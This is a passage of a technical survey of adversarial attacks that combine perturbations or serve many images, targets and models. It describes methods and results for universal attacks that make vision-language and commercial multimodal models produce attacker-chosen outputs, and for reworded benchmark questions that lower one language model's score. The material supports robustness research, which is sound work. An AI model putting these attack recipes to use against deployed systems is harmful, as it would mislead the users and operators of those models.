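| Attack | Average success (%) | Similarity to the original (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| DAASH, one stage | 51.9 | 98.5 |
| DAASH, two stages | 99.5 | 94.6 |
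| DAASH, three stages | 99.8 | 94.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack alone | 84.1 | 94.4 |
| AutoAttack alone | 76.8 | 92.1 |

With one stage, DAASH is just a weighted average of perturbations, and it did worse than either of the single attacks in the table. This fits the linear argument, although the learned weights also reduced success somewhat in exchange for similarity. Nearly all the gain came from adding a second stage, which restarts every attack from an already altered image. Nafi and colleagues attribute this gain to escaping poor local optima. But similarity also fell by almost 4 points, so the two-stage attack makes a larger change, which could also explain the gain. The ablation cannot separate these two explanations.

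The comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack is more informative, because its similarity score is almost the same as three-stage DAASH's. Without clean-up, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time. DAASH did better only after clean-up, for example succeeding 99.9% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with 87.7% for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops pushing once the network makes a mistake, while DAASH's loss keeps lowering confidence in the right label. So at nearly equal similarity, composing attacks pushed images further past the point of misclassification but did not fool more of them before clean-up. DAASH did beat AutoAttack on both similarity and success.

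### Training against many kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh's theorems describe an extreme case. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a less extreme argument for why training against noise and training against colour changes make different demands on a network. The argument uses g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a network to resist small noise, g must be short, so that no small change raises the loss much. For it to resist small colour changes, g must be perpendicular to every direction in which recolouring can move the image.

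The network also has to tell the classes apart, which Xie and colleagues model by requiring g · u ≥ C for some direction u that matters to the task. The shortest gradient that meets this condition has length C/‖u‖. If g must also be perpendicular to the colour directions, only the part of u perpendicular to them contributes to g · u. When u makes an angle θ with the space of colour directions, the minimum length grows to C/(‖u‖ sin θ). At 30° the network can still meet both conditions, but complete resistance to small colour changes would double its minimum sensitivity to small noise. There is no increase if u is already perpendicular to the colour directions.

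Their experiments show that joint training can make a network much more robust to some attacks than to others. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 for one network design. RAMP and MNG are earlier methods for training against several attacks, and ACE is an attack that applies a colour filter. The last column averages over two noise attacks and five colour attacks.

| Training method | ℓ∞ noise | ACE | Average over seven attacks |
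|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| MNG | 4.7 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Averaging the losses of all attacks | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

TaFD avoids part of the conflict by using different parameters for different attacks. Noise tends to alter fine detail, while colour attacks tend to shift large areas together, so the two affect an image's frequency spectrum differently. A small classifier predicts which family of attack was used on an image, and parts of the network then process the image with filters specialised for that family. On CIFAR-10, TaFD averaged 60.2%, compared with 54.7% for the next-best method, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it averaged 12.2%, below MNG's 14.1%.

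Xie and colleagues attacked TaFD by trying to fool its sorting classifier and cause a wrong final prediction at the same time. The attack often sent images to the wrong filters but did not lower robust accuracy. Choosing a filter is a discrete step with no gradient, so their attacks used an approximate gradient. Given what happened with the MNIST networks, a gradient-free attack would be a useful check. A more basic gap is that they applied the attacks one at a time. An image with both noise and a colour shift doesn't belong to either family, so a design that sorts images by family may handle it badly.

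The straightforward way to train against many attacks is to generate every one at every training step, so computation becomes a problem as the list grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks against 21 kinds of change, including three types of noise, fog, snow, blur and JPEG artefacts. They first trained a network on one kind after another, for three epochs each, and recorded how each round affected accuracy against the others. Training on noise improved accuracy against most of the other changes, but training on most of the others reduced accuracy against noise. Across all pairs, the losses outweighed the gains.

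Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, uses one attack per step. It favours attacks whose recent use has lowered the loss on both that attack and the others, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely used. The table shows robust accuracy (%) as a weighted average over the 21 attacks.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | – |
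| One attack per step, fixed cycle | 51.2 | 27.1 | 53.0 | 2,375 |
| One attack per step, random | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| Calibrated Adversarial Sampling | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |
| All attacks at every step (PCGrad) | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |

Sampling one attack at a time during training gives nearly the same accuracy as using all 21, with about a twentieth of the computation. Most of the benefit comes from sampling itself, since random sampling takes as little computation as calibrated sampling and is at most half a point less accurate on both CIFAR datasets. Calibration helps more on SVHN, where it adds almost 2 points. Cycling through the attacks in a fixed order was the least accurate sampling method on all three datasets, so order has some effect in training too.

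*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of defending one network against ℓ∞ noise of several sizes, but the network takes the size of the noise as an extra input.

The robust accuracies reported for TaFD and Calibrated Adversarial Sampling are averages over separate attacks, which is the most lenient way to score a defence. A union adversary picks the worst attack for each image, and an affine adversary can also mix attacks. Accuracy against the union adversary can never be higher than the average, and accuracy against the affine adversary can never be higher than accuracy against the union adversary. For Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network facing noise and rotation, accuracy was 72.4% on average, 65.7% against the union adversary and 56.0% against the affine adversary. A defence that averages 31.9% over seven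 attacks could therefore have much lower accuracy against a union adversary, and lower still against an affine one.

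## How many inputs and targets can one perturbation serve?

Most of the attacks in the previous sections compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that causes errors when added to most images. It can be made by merging perturbations that each fool the model on a single image, which also tests how well separate perturbations combine.

### Merging corrections for many images

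Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build the pattern v step by step. They start with v = 0 and go through a set of training images, doing the following for each image xᵢ:

1. Add v to xᵢ. If this already changes the network's label, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δvᵢ that pushes xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
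3. Add Δvᵢ to v and project the result back to the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest vector that the budget allows.

They pass through the images repeatedly until v fools a large enough share of them. For a per-pixel budget, the projection is the clipping described earlier. For a Euclidean budget, it shortens v if v is too long.

They used 10,000 ImageNet training images and a limit of 10/255 per pixel, then tested v on 50,000 images not used to build it. It changed the label of 93.7% of them on VGG-F, 84.0% on ResNet-152 and 77.8% on VGG-19, the lowest rate among six networks. These fooling rates count any change of label, including from one wrong label to another. A perturbation built from only 500 training images, one for every two classes, changed the label of more than 30% of new images on GoogLeNet.

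Corrections for different images can be merged into one vector, but the method matters. This algorithm computes each correction to account for the ones already in v. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried adding up perturbations made separately for each image and rescaling the sum. On the network CaffeNet, the algorithm's universal perturbation fooled 85% of images at a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image. The plain sum did far worse at the same length, and a random vector fooled only 10%. However, the algorithm also skips images that v already fools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of accounting for earlier corrections.

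*Fast-UAP* (2019) refines the merging step by using the orientation of the per-image vectors. This raised fooling rates by an average of 6.64% on the networks the perturbations were built for.

Merging works partly because the directions that fool different images are related. The smallest perturbation that fools an image points straight at the nearest decision boundary. If these directions were unrelated from image to image, the best universal perturbation would be little better than random noise, which has to be about ten times as long to fool a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions for many images and found that most lay close to a small subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of the roughly 150,000-dimensional image space fooled 38% of new images. That is well short of 85%, so the shared subspace explains only part of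 the result, and the algorithm also has to pick a good direction within it.

These perturbations work on many inputs but push them towards only a few wrong labels. On GoogLeNet, they pushed most classes towards a handful of dominant labels, even though the algorithm was given no target labels.

### Sparing some classes

An attacker who wants different effects on different images has to make one vector do conflicting things. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to send one class to a chosen wrong label while leaving all other classes alone. Their loss has one term for each aim:

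L = L_target + α L_others

On ImageNet, with a budget of 15/255, the perturbation sent about 75% of the chosen class to the chosen label, along with about 16% of everything else. Without the second term, it moved nearly all of the chosen class but also 74.5% of the rest. The weight α balances moving the chosen class against leaving other classes alone. In one test, raising α from 0.1 to 2 cut the spillover from 60.6% to 9.0%, while the success rate fell only from 98% to 90%. At α = 10, the attack stopped working completely.

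Sending three classes to one label was harder. Success fell to 67–70% on the three networks with reported averages, and spillover rose to 26–29%. Benz and colleagues mention only limited success in sending several classes to several labels.

### A separate target for every image

The problem gets much easier if the perturbation doesn't have to work on new images. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, takes n images X₁ to X_n, picks a target class cᵢ for each at random, and looks for a single perturbation P that sends every image to its own target. The loss is the average cross-entropy against those targets:

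L(P) = (1/n) Σ CE(f(Xᵢ + P), cᵢ)

An ordinary gradient-based optimiser then adjusts P. Against a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 224 × 224-pixel inputs, 200 steps were enough to hit every target in batches of up to about 160 images. Larger batches gave more hits in total but also some misses. Fort suspects that the optimiser concentrates on the easier images in a large batch, so the hit count for large batches overstates how many images one perturbation can reliably handle.

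Higher resolution allows more simultaneous targets. Fort suggests, judging by eye from his plots, that the number of targets grows in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution. If so, it grows far more slowly than the number of values the attacker can adjust, which is 3,072 at 32 × 32 and 150,528 at 224 × 224.

The largest change these perturbations make to any pixel falls as resolution rises, but Fort describes it as still large compared with the common limit of 8/255. His results therefore don't show how many images one perturbation could serve within that limit.

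The network matters more than the images. Random noise was as easy to attack as photographs, but networks trained on randomly shuffled labels were easier to attack, and averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the number of images one perturbation could redirect.

### What the number of targets implies

Fort uses these results to estimate how many regions of confident classification surround an image. Suppose there are N of them within reach, which gives the attacker N candidate perturbations to try. With C classes, a candidate has a 1/C chance of sending any one image to its target, and so a (1/C)ⁿ chance of succeeding on all n. The attacker can expect at least one candidate to work if

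N × (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1

The largest number of images is therefore n ≈ log N / log C, or N ≈ Cⁿ. For n = 100 and C = 1,000, that gives 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ regions. Fort argues that a defender could never add examples from all of them to the training data.

The calculation assumes that every candidate lands in a confident region, that all classes are equally common there, and that each image's outcome is independent of the others'. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found dominant labels, which is evidence against the classes being equally common, at least for their networks.

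A bigger problem is that multi-attacks can work even when N is small. With only two classes and a flat boundary near each image, each image has just two regions around it, and the formula gives n = log 2 / log 2 = 1. But if the boundaries near n images face in linearly independent directions, a large enough perturbation can put every image on whichever side the attacker chooses. One perturbation can then serve as many images as each image has pixel values.

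There are 10³⁰⁰ ways to assign one of 1,000 classes to each of 100 images. Even if an attacker can reach all of them, there need not be 10³⁰⁰ regions around any one image, because each assignment describes the labels of all 100 images together.

Fort's experiments on single images are better evidence that the input space around them is complicated. In one, he optimised a perturbation P so that the class assigned to a picture of an aeroplane, X, depended on how many times P was added. The network assigned X + P to class 111, X + 2P to class 222, and so on up to class 555 for X + 5P. A linear classifier could do this only if it already ranked the five classes in that order on the clean image, from highest score to lowest, which is unlikely for classes chosen in advance. Another perturbation produced ten chosen classes in ten steps.

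A perturbation can also produce the same label across a wide range of strengths. Fort optimised another perturbation, P, to make an image of a bird be classified as a nematode at every whole-number multiple from P to 60P, and the image kept that label up to about 160P.

He then optimised two perturbations, P_x and P_y, together so that the combinations αP_x + βP_y gave chosen classes at 288 points on a grid of α and β values. Plotted as a map, the classes spell "AGI" and form a tortoise. A linear classifier could not produce these shapes, because each of its classes covers a single convex area of such a map. If an attacker designs two perturbations together, their sum can have almost any effect, whatever each does alone.

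### Perturbations built on several images differ in kind

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found evidence that a universal perturbation is not simply a combination of ordinary ones, each with a smaller share of the budget. They mainly used a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet categories, and they aimed each perturbation at one chosen category.

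When magnified, perturbations made for single images look like noise, but universal ones contain recognisable fragments such as bird heads and car outlines. When Park and colleagues cut out patches and tested them separately, the most recognisable patches were the most effective. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while single-image ones dropped to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels.

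Their main experiment measures how much a new network can learn from a perturbation. They added perturbations to images, relabelled each image with the category its perturbation aimed at, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. The new labels had nothing to do with the original images, so anything useful the network learned had to come from the perturbations. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of images used to build each perturbation, at a Euclidean budget of 6.

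| Images per perturbation | Accuracy of the new network (%) | Loss compared with one image (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | – |
| 2 | 57.1 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 57.4 | 17.1 |
| 16 | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| 32 | 21.8 | 52.7 |
| 256 | 19.1 | 55.4 |

Accuracy falls 17 points when one perturbation has to serve just two images instead of one, and splitting the budget between them does not seem to explain the drop. When Park and colleagues made a perturbation for one image with half the budget, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than with the full budget.

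Halving the length is a harsh test, because two perpendicular perturbations that share a Euclidean budget each keep about 71% of their length. But accuracy was about the same at half and full length, so an intermediate length is unlikely to change the result. Of the cases in the table, Park and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the single-image one. For fully universal perturbations, tuning raised accuracy only to 23.2%, so tuning probably doesn't explain the 17-point drop either.

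The test rules out simple budget sharing as the explanation for the lost signal. It doesn't measure how well the perturbations attack or explain why the signal falls. Park and colleagues suggest that the perturbation has to interact with different features in different images. Training a network on the sum of two half-size perturbations, each made for one of the two images, would be a useful further comparison.

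### Several targets on new images

Fort's perturbations serve many targets but only work on the images used to build them. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a universal perturbation with several targets, for models that take an image and a question and reply in text. Each category of image has its own target text, and the same perturbation is meant to make the model output that text for new images in the category. An attempt counts as a success only if the model outputs the target text exactly.

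The perturbation can change pixels freely, but only in a frame six pixels wide or in four small corner patches. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters. With the frame, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL was 93% for two targets, 66% for five and 31% for nine.

Li and colleagues explain the effect by expanding the model's image encoder φ around the perturbation δ:

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J_δ x

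Here J_δ is the matrix of first derivatives at δ. The first term is the same for every image and moves them all to an unusual part of the encoder's output space. The second depends on the image and pushes different categories in different directions from there. As this predicts, when they added the perturbation to a black image, the encoder's output landed in the middle of its outputs for the other perturbed images. But they measured a considerable error in the approximation and treat it only as a qualitative guide.

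One limit doesn't depend on the approximation. If the encoder never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then

‖φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xⱼ + δ)‖ ≤ L ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Two similar images therefore can't end up far apart, whatever the perturbation, which makes it hard to give them very different targets. This limit applies to pairs of images and doesn't determine how many targets are possible.

Success falls as the number of targets grows, which Li and colleagues attribute to the perturbation's limited capacity. The corners have only 1,600 pixels, compared with 7,056 for the frame, and with the corners, success on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL fell to zero at eight targets. Their results for five targets suggest that capacity is only part of the explanation.

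| Model | Frame: training images (%) | Frame: new images (%) | Corners: training images (%) | Corners: new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97 | 63 | 67 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90 | 66 | 63 | 45 |
| InternVL3 | 97 | 80 | 92 | 82 |

The frame perturbation fit nearly all the training images, and most of its failures were on new images, which more training images might fix. The corner perturbation could not fit even the training images on two of the three models, which looks much more like a lack of capacity.

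### Universal attacks on commercial models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, attacked commercial models whose parameters they could not see. They built each perturbation on public image encoders, with a budget of 16/255, to make any picture look to the model like one chosen target picture. On images not used to build the perturbation, it succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% against Claude. (None of these is a current model.)

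The standard for success here is fairly loose. The model describes both the attacked picture and the target picture, and the attack succeeds if a judge model rates the descriptions' similarity above 0.3. On GPT-4o, only 9.9% of the descriptions of attacked pictures contained all three of the target's keywords.

Their experiments also show what a perturbation gives up by serving more images. The table gives success rates against GPT-4o.

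| Images used to build the perturbation | Success on those images (%) | Success on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 42.3 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 61.7 |

When one perturbation was made from 20 images instead of two, its success rate fell by less than ten percentage points on the images used to make it and rose by more than 50 points on new ones. By comparison, the strongest attack that makes a separate perturbation for each image succeeded 93.0% of the time on its own images, but only 3.3% of the time when Lu and colleagues applied those perturbations to other images.

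Other recent attacks use more than one universal change at a time. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a universal image perturbation with a universal word substitution. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that take several images at once. It adds a different universal perturbation to each of two images, with a budget of 12/255, and leaves the rest clean. It trains the perturbations together, partly to make the model attend more to the altered images when it processes the clean ones.

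Ishmam and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.8% across seven models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Going from one perturbation to two helped considerably, but adding more made little difference. The two perturbations are on separate images, so they don't alter the same pixels. Ishmam and colleagues don't report results for two perturbations trained separately, so the gain could come from having two altered images, from the joint training, or from both.

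### Adding two finished universal perturbations

The most direct test would be to make two universal perturbations separately, add them, fit the sum to the budget and measure its fooling rate. Such tests are rare, and no study in this section reports one.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (2020) trains a network that turns random noise vectors into universal perturbations for audio. Mixing two noise vectors in various proportions produced perturbations about as effective as those from either vector alone. This is close to combining two perturbations, but it mixes the generator's inputs. Because the generator is non-linear, its output is generally not a mixture of the two finished perturbations.

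Lu and colleagues average perturbations that were each optimised for a different target, but they use the average only as a starting point for further optimisation. Starting from the average raised success on new images against GPT-4o from 52.0% to 61.7%, so the average contains something useful for many targets. They don't report how well it works as an attack by itself.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different shuffle of the training images. Any two were nearly perpendicular, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1. By the arithmetic in the first section, the sum of two, rescaled to fit a Euclidean budget, should have about 1.4 times their average effect in a linear model. There would be no such gain under a per-pixel limit if both perturbations change most pixels by the full amount allowed. Interactions between the two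 would probably increase their combined effect if both push images towards the same dominant labels.

Park and colleagues doubt that such perturbations are as different as their inner products suggest. When they generated several for the same target, they saw similar patterns in different places. Adding two of these might mostly give an attacker extra copies of the same pattern, each weaker than before. One of their experiments suggests that extra copies don't necessarily help. When they replaced the least effective patches of universal perturbations that had a per-pixel limit with copies of the most effective ones, the success rate went down. In combination with the rest, the weak patches had been contributing something that a second copy of the best patch could not replace.

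## Can one perturbation fool several models at once, each in a chosen way?

An attacker can look for one change to a single image that works on a whole model pool, a set of separate models that all receive the same input. The attacks in this section are white-box for every model in the pool. The next section covers models outside it.

### Adding up the losses

Let Fᵢ(δ) be the attack loss on model i, which falls as the perturbation δ gets closer to producing the answer the attacker wants from that model. The simplest joint attack gives each of the K models a weight and minimises the weighted sum within the budget:

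w₁F₁(δ) + w₂F₂(δ) + … + w_K F_K(δ)

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) used a sum of this kind to train a network that generates perturbations, with weights that depend on how hard each model is to fool. The table shows how often the paper's universal perturbations, at a Euclidean length of 2,000, changed the label on ImageNet.

| Perturbation built on | Success on VGG-16 (%) | Success on VGG-19 (%) |
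|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9 | 89.6 |
| VGG-19 | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| Both | 90.5 | 90.1 |

The joint perturbation scores 3 to 5 points lower on each network than a perturbation built for that network alone. Its worse result on the two networks is 90.1%, only half a point above the worse result of the VGG-16 perturbation. The gain is small because the two networks are so similar that a perturbation built for one already fools the other.

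Some attacks average the models' outputs and treat the result as a single classifier. The average can hide a model that the attack has barely affected. Suppose two models give the attacker's target label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Averaging the two losses instead gives (0.02 + 3.91)/2, or about 1.97, almost all of it from the second model. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), targeted attacks that combined losses did better than those that averaged probabilities when both ran for the same number of steps.

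### Why an average can neglect the hardest model

Even a sum of losses treats a small gain on an easy model as equal to the same gain on a hard one, so the optimiser tends to go wherever progress is cheapest. An attacker who needs every model to fail would do better to minimise the largest loss in the pool:

minimise over δ: max(F₁(δ), …, F_K(δ))

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, rewrite this as a contest over the weights. One side chooses δ to make the weighted sum small, and the other chooses weights, which must add up to 1, to make it large. The second side's best move is to put all the weight on the model with the largest loss. In practice this makes the search unstable, because the weight can jump from one model to another. They therefore subtract a penalty,

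(γ/2) ‖w − 1/K‖²

which pulls the weights towards equality. With γ near zero the attack targets the worst case, and with a very large γ it becomes the plain average. The algorithm alternates between one gradient step on δ and one on the weights, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary joint attack.

They tested both versions on four MNIST networks, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each network's remaining accuracy and the share of images on which all four failed.

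| Objective | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | All four fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.1 | 0.1 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 48.2 |
| Worst case | 2.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 90.2 |

With equal weights, the attack fooled A and B on almost every image, but C and D still classified more than a third of the images correctly. The worst-case version's success rate was about one percentage point lower on A and B and about 30 points higher on each of C and D. Its weights were larger for the networks that were harder to fool. From largest to smallest, they settled in the order C, D, A, B, the same order as the networks' accuracies under the equal-weight attack.

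The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the joint success rate rose by an average of 17.5% in relative terms. The worst-case objective can also lower average performance. When Wang and colleagues applied it to groups of five images instead of a group of models, it fooled one MNIST network on all five images in a group more often (25.8% against 19.2%) but on fewer images overall (42.8% against 51.8%).

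### When no single perturbation fools every model

Sometimes no choice of weights will help. Suppose an image is at 0 on a line, and one model makes mistakes only above 1 and another only below −1. One perturbation can fool either model, but not both.

If the defender uses only one of the models and the attacker doesn't know which, the attacker does best by choosing at random between the two perturbations. Each model then fails half the time. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) treats the general case as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a model and the attacker picks a probability distribution over perturbations.

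The algorithm starts with equal weights on the models and builds the best joint perturbation it can find. It then lowers each model's weight according to how badly that perturbation fooled it, so the next perturbation concentrates on the models that were fooled least. After 30 rounds the attacker has 30 perturbations and uses one at random.

They tried this on five ImageNet networks and 100 images, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 0.8 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For each image, they recorded the highest accuracy among the five models. When the attack is a single perturbation, the average over all images is the share that at least one model still classifies correctly.

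| Attack | Mean accuracy of the five models (%) | Accuracy of the best model for each image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best perturbation built on one model | 70.2 | 99 |
| Attack on the averaged outputs | 26.2 | 55 |
| One perturbation from a sum of losses | 16.2 | 36 |
| Random choice from 30 perturbations | 15.1 | 24.2 |

A perturbation built on one network almost never fooled all five. Attacking the averaged outputs did better, but it only has to make the wrong scores outweigh the right ones in total, which can happen while several models still answer correctly. (The comparison with the sum of losses isn't perfectly clean, because the two attacks used different optimisers.)

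Randomising barely changed the mean accuracy but cut the best model's accuracy by 12 points. Some of that drop may come from images where no single perturbation could have fooled all five models. Some may also come from the extra rounds, which gave the search more chances to find a perturbation that fools all five.

With n linear classifiers and k labels, the input space divides into at most kⁿ convex regions, one for each possible list of answers. An attacker facing a few classifiers can check every region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding a perturbation with an exactly specified expected loss is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof doesn't show that finding the largest loss is equally hard, because in the example it constructs, one perturbation easily fools every classifier. They also show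 that if some perturbation within the budget fools every model in a set of two-class linear models, gradient descent on a weighted sum of suitable losses gets arbitrarily close to such a perturbation.

### Choosing each model's answer

Each of those regions corresponds to one answer from each model, so an attacker who can reach any region can choose every model's answer. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, tested how far this is possible on MNIST. They trained five convolutional networks with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starting weights. Each network classified at least 95% of test images correctly.

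Their joint loss compares each model's output probabilities pᵢ with the output the attacker wants:

J(x) = Σ ‖pᵢ(x) − eᵢ‖²

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 at the chosen label for model i and 0 elsewhere. To have a model classify the input correctly, the attacker chooses the true label for it.

They took 25 images of the digit 0 and four of the networks, which form 15 non-empty subsets. For every subset and every image, they tried to make the networks in the subset classify the image as 9 while the rest still classified it as 0. Modified versions of two standard attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the fast gradient sign method, both succeeded every time. In a further test, they randomly chose a wrong target label for each network under attack, and the modified gradient sign method again succeeded for all 15 subsets.

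Khan and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by adding up the absolute changes to all pixels, and they plotted only averages, so it is hard to compare their attacks with those that have a fixed per-pixel limit. Surprisingly, fooling more of the four networks took smaller perturbations on average than fooling fewer. They suggest that their algorithms were not finding the smallest perturbations.

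Another possible explanation is that fooling one model without also fooling a similar one takes a larger perturbation. Suppose two models are roughly linear near the image, and each has one direction in which the smallest perturbation fools it. That perturbation has length 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B. If the directions are perpendicular, fooling A alone takes a perturbation of length 1, and fooling both takes √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

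If the directions have a cosine of 0.9 instead, a push of 1 towards A's boundary also moves B by 0.9 and fools both. To fool A without fooling B, the perturbation must limit B's movement to 0.5. The shortest one that does so has length

√((1² − 2 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5²) / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 1.36

So when two models are very similar, fooling both can take a smaller change than fooling only the harder one.

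*Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets* (Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2020) reports a larger test on ImageNet, using three small networks of different designs (MobileNet, MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile), three sizes of DenseNet, and all six together. The attack treats each model as linear around the current image, which turns the chosen labels into a set of inequalities, one per model. It steps towards satisfying them and then recomputes the approximation. One version always moves towards the target of the model furthest from its chosen label, while another averages the directions for all the models that have not yet reached theirs.

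They tried four kinds of target:

- the same wrong label for every model, chosen by the attack from the ten most plausible
- a random wrong label for each model
- the label that the models collectively ranked as least likely
- a set of unlikely labels whose directions conflicted as much as possible.

Every attempt succeeded, on 53 images for the small networks, 74 for the DenseNets and 52 for all six. In one example, the six networks labelled a picture of a lizard as a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple. Perturbation size, measured as the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of colour values, averaged less than 1% of the 0–255 range even with six models. The harder targets took far more steps than the easiest, but the changes were still invisible.

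The DenseNets needed somewhat smaller perturbations than the three different designs. Megyeri and colleagues had expected the opposite, since similar models should be hard to pull towards unrelated labels. The linear example above would also have predicted the opposite for conflicting labels, so it doesn't fully explain the result. However, the two sets of models differ in more than similarity, and the linear example ignores how the boundaries curve.

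These attacks can adjust so many pixels that having to meet a few conditions at once restricts them little. An attacker who can change only a few words has much less freedom. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models, to lower one model's score without changing the others'. They used 285 questions and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters.

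An ordinary word-substitution attack on Mistral-7B cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 47%, but Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also lost 5 or 6 points each. The researchers then added a rule that accepts an edit only if the target answers wrongly and the other models answer correctly. Mistral's accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. The rule protects the other two models by design, so their stable scores are less informative than the fact that Mistral lost at least as much accuracy as before.

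A selective attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. With the same rule, Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58%, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. Dubrovsky and colleagues report larger effects for some other combinations, but several of those figures come only from college chemistry questions.

### How many inputs does it take to break a pool?

Fooling every model with one perturbation is the extreme case. An attacker may be able to send several inputs, each of which breaks part of the pool. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (October 2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define a measure for this situation. For a pool of M models and a required coverage c, systemic adversarial robustness is

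SAR = k\*/M

where k\* is the smallest number of permitted inputs that together compromise at least a share c of the models. A model counts once any of the inputs makes it fail. A low value means that a few inputs can break most of the pool. If no set of inputs reaches the required coverage, the value is 1.

Suppose a pool contains models A, B, C and D, and the attacker has three effective inputs:

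- input 1 fools A and B
- input 2 fools C and D
- input 3 fools B and C.

Inputs 1 and 2 together fool every model in the pool, so SAR at full coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. At half coverage, one input is enough and SAR is 0.25. If each model needed its own input, SAR at full coverage would be 1. The individual attack success rate would be 100% in both cases, since every model fails on at least one input.

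Finding the smallest such collection is the set-cover problem, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are models, and each input's set contains the models it fools. Set cover is NP-hard in general, and here the sets are also not known in advance. The only way to find one is to run an attack and see which models fail.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate SAR greedily. They run a joint attack on the whole pool, remove the models it fools, attack the rest together, and repeat until they reach the required coverage. If a joint attack fools none of the models, they attack one model alone and drop it from the search if that attack also fails.

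In the example, each of the three inputs fools two models, so the search might start with input 3. It would then need both other inputs to fool A and D, which gives an estimate of 3/4 instead of 2/4.

A theorem limits how much this can matter. Let τ be the number of models the attacker must break, and suppose every joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the remaining models that the best possible input would fool. The number of inputs found, k̂, then satisfies

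k\* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) k\*

Let r be the number of models still needed. An optimal set of k\* inputs could together cover all r, so at least one of those inputs covers r/k\* or more. The attack finds an input that covers at least α times that many, so each round multiplies r by at most 1 − α/k\*. After about (k\*/α) ln τ rounds, r is below one and must therefore be zero. In the example, with α = 1, the bound is 2 × (1 + ln 4), or about 4.8 inputs, which is looser than the obvious limit of four.

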